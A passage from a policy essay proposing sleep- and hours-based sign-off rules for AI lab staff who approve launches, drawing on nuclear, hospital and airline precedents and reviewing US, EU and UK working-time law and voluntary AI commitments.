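Salaried researchers don't have clear shifts, and they may do some of their best thinking outside working hours. The scheme doesn't need to count that time. Nuclear plants count the time a person spends performing duties for the company, and a lab could similarly count meetings, reviews, tests and on-call work. The sign-off rule doesn't require counting work hours at all, because it depends on sleep and time awake. Approvers report both themselves and may misreport them, but having to enter a false figure before a launch may at least make them hesitate.

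Work at home is harder to track. The nuclear rules exempt unscheduled tasks, such as phone calls, if they total no more than about 30 minutes in a break. A longer call counts as work, so it can force a later start the next day. A lab could use the same threshold for alerts. But 30 minutes at 3 a.m. can ruin a night's sleep, so the lab should also ask on-call staff how often alerts woke them. Timestamps on code and approvals would help catch gross under-reporting. The lab should not use wearable monitors to police individuals, since people who fear for their jobs may leave the device at home.

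Limits on hours can also increase workload. In the ROSTERS hospital trial, errors rose when shorter shifts left each doctor with more patients. This is the most serious objection to limits, so a lab should track how many changes or transcripts each person handles and delay the launch when the number gets too high. Limits also create handovers. The NRC lets plants leave handover time out of the hours they count, which removes a reason to rush it. In a 2014 study of nine children's hospitals, Amy Starmer and colleagues found that medical errors fell by 23% after the hospitals trained doctors to hand over patients in a standard way. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements could explain part of the drop.

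The scheme costs little enough for a lab to start alone, even if its rivals don't adopt it. A later rule could bind all labs equally, as Part 117 binds American passenger airlines. It could also borrow the exception for fatigue risk management systems (FRMS), which would let a lab run 75-hour weeks if it had data to prove that its staff were safe working them.

### What current law and commitments require

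American law does little to limit the hours lab employees work. The Fair Labor Standards Act sets no maximum working week for adults. It requires extra pay after 40 hours, but exempts many salaried professionals, managers and computer specialists. These exemptions probably cover most researchers and engineers at AI labs, so the labs don't have to pay them more for working longer weeks.

The European Union's rules are stricter on paper. Its Working Time Directive limits work to an average of 48 hours a week, generally measured over up to four months, and requires 11 hours of rest a day and a day off each week. Countries can let individual workers opt out of the 48-hour limit, and can exempt people who control their own working time. A lab might claim that exemption for its researchers, although the EU's top court has read it narrowly. In 2019 the court ruled that countries must make employers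 keep reliable records of daily hours, so a lab's European offices may already have much of the data that an incident report would need.

The UK kept the 48-hour weekly limit after leaving the EU and normally averages it over 17 weeks. Workers can opt out in writing and can later cancel the opt-out with between a week and three months' notice. Even without opting out, someone could work four 74-hour weeks, because thirteen 40-hour weeks would bring the average down to 48. The right to 11 hours of daily rest would protect them more during those four weeks, and it still applies to workers who opt out of the weekly limit.

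Rules written for AI deal with working hours only indirectly. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, developers of the most capable models should give risk assessment enough staff and resources and analyse the root causes of serious incidents. Neither provision limits hours or requires companies to disclose them, but a regulator could reasonably ask whether a team of three working through the night counts as enough staff.

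The White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments by leading AI companies, is due to produce minimum standards for internal controls in January 2027. The sign-off rule, the second approver at night and the record of hours are internal controls in the ordinary sense. Outside auditors could check them from approval logs and rosters without judging whether a model is safe.
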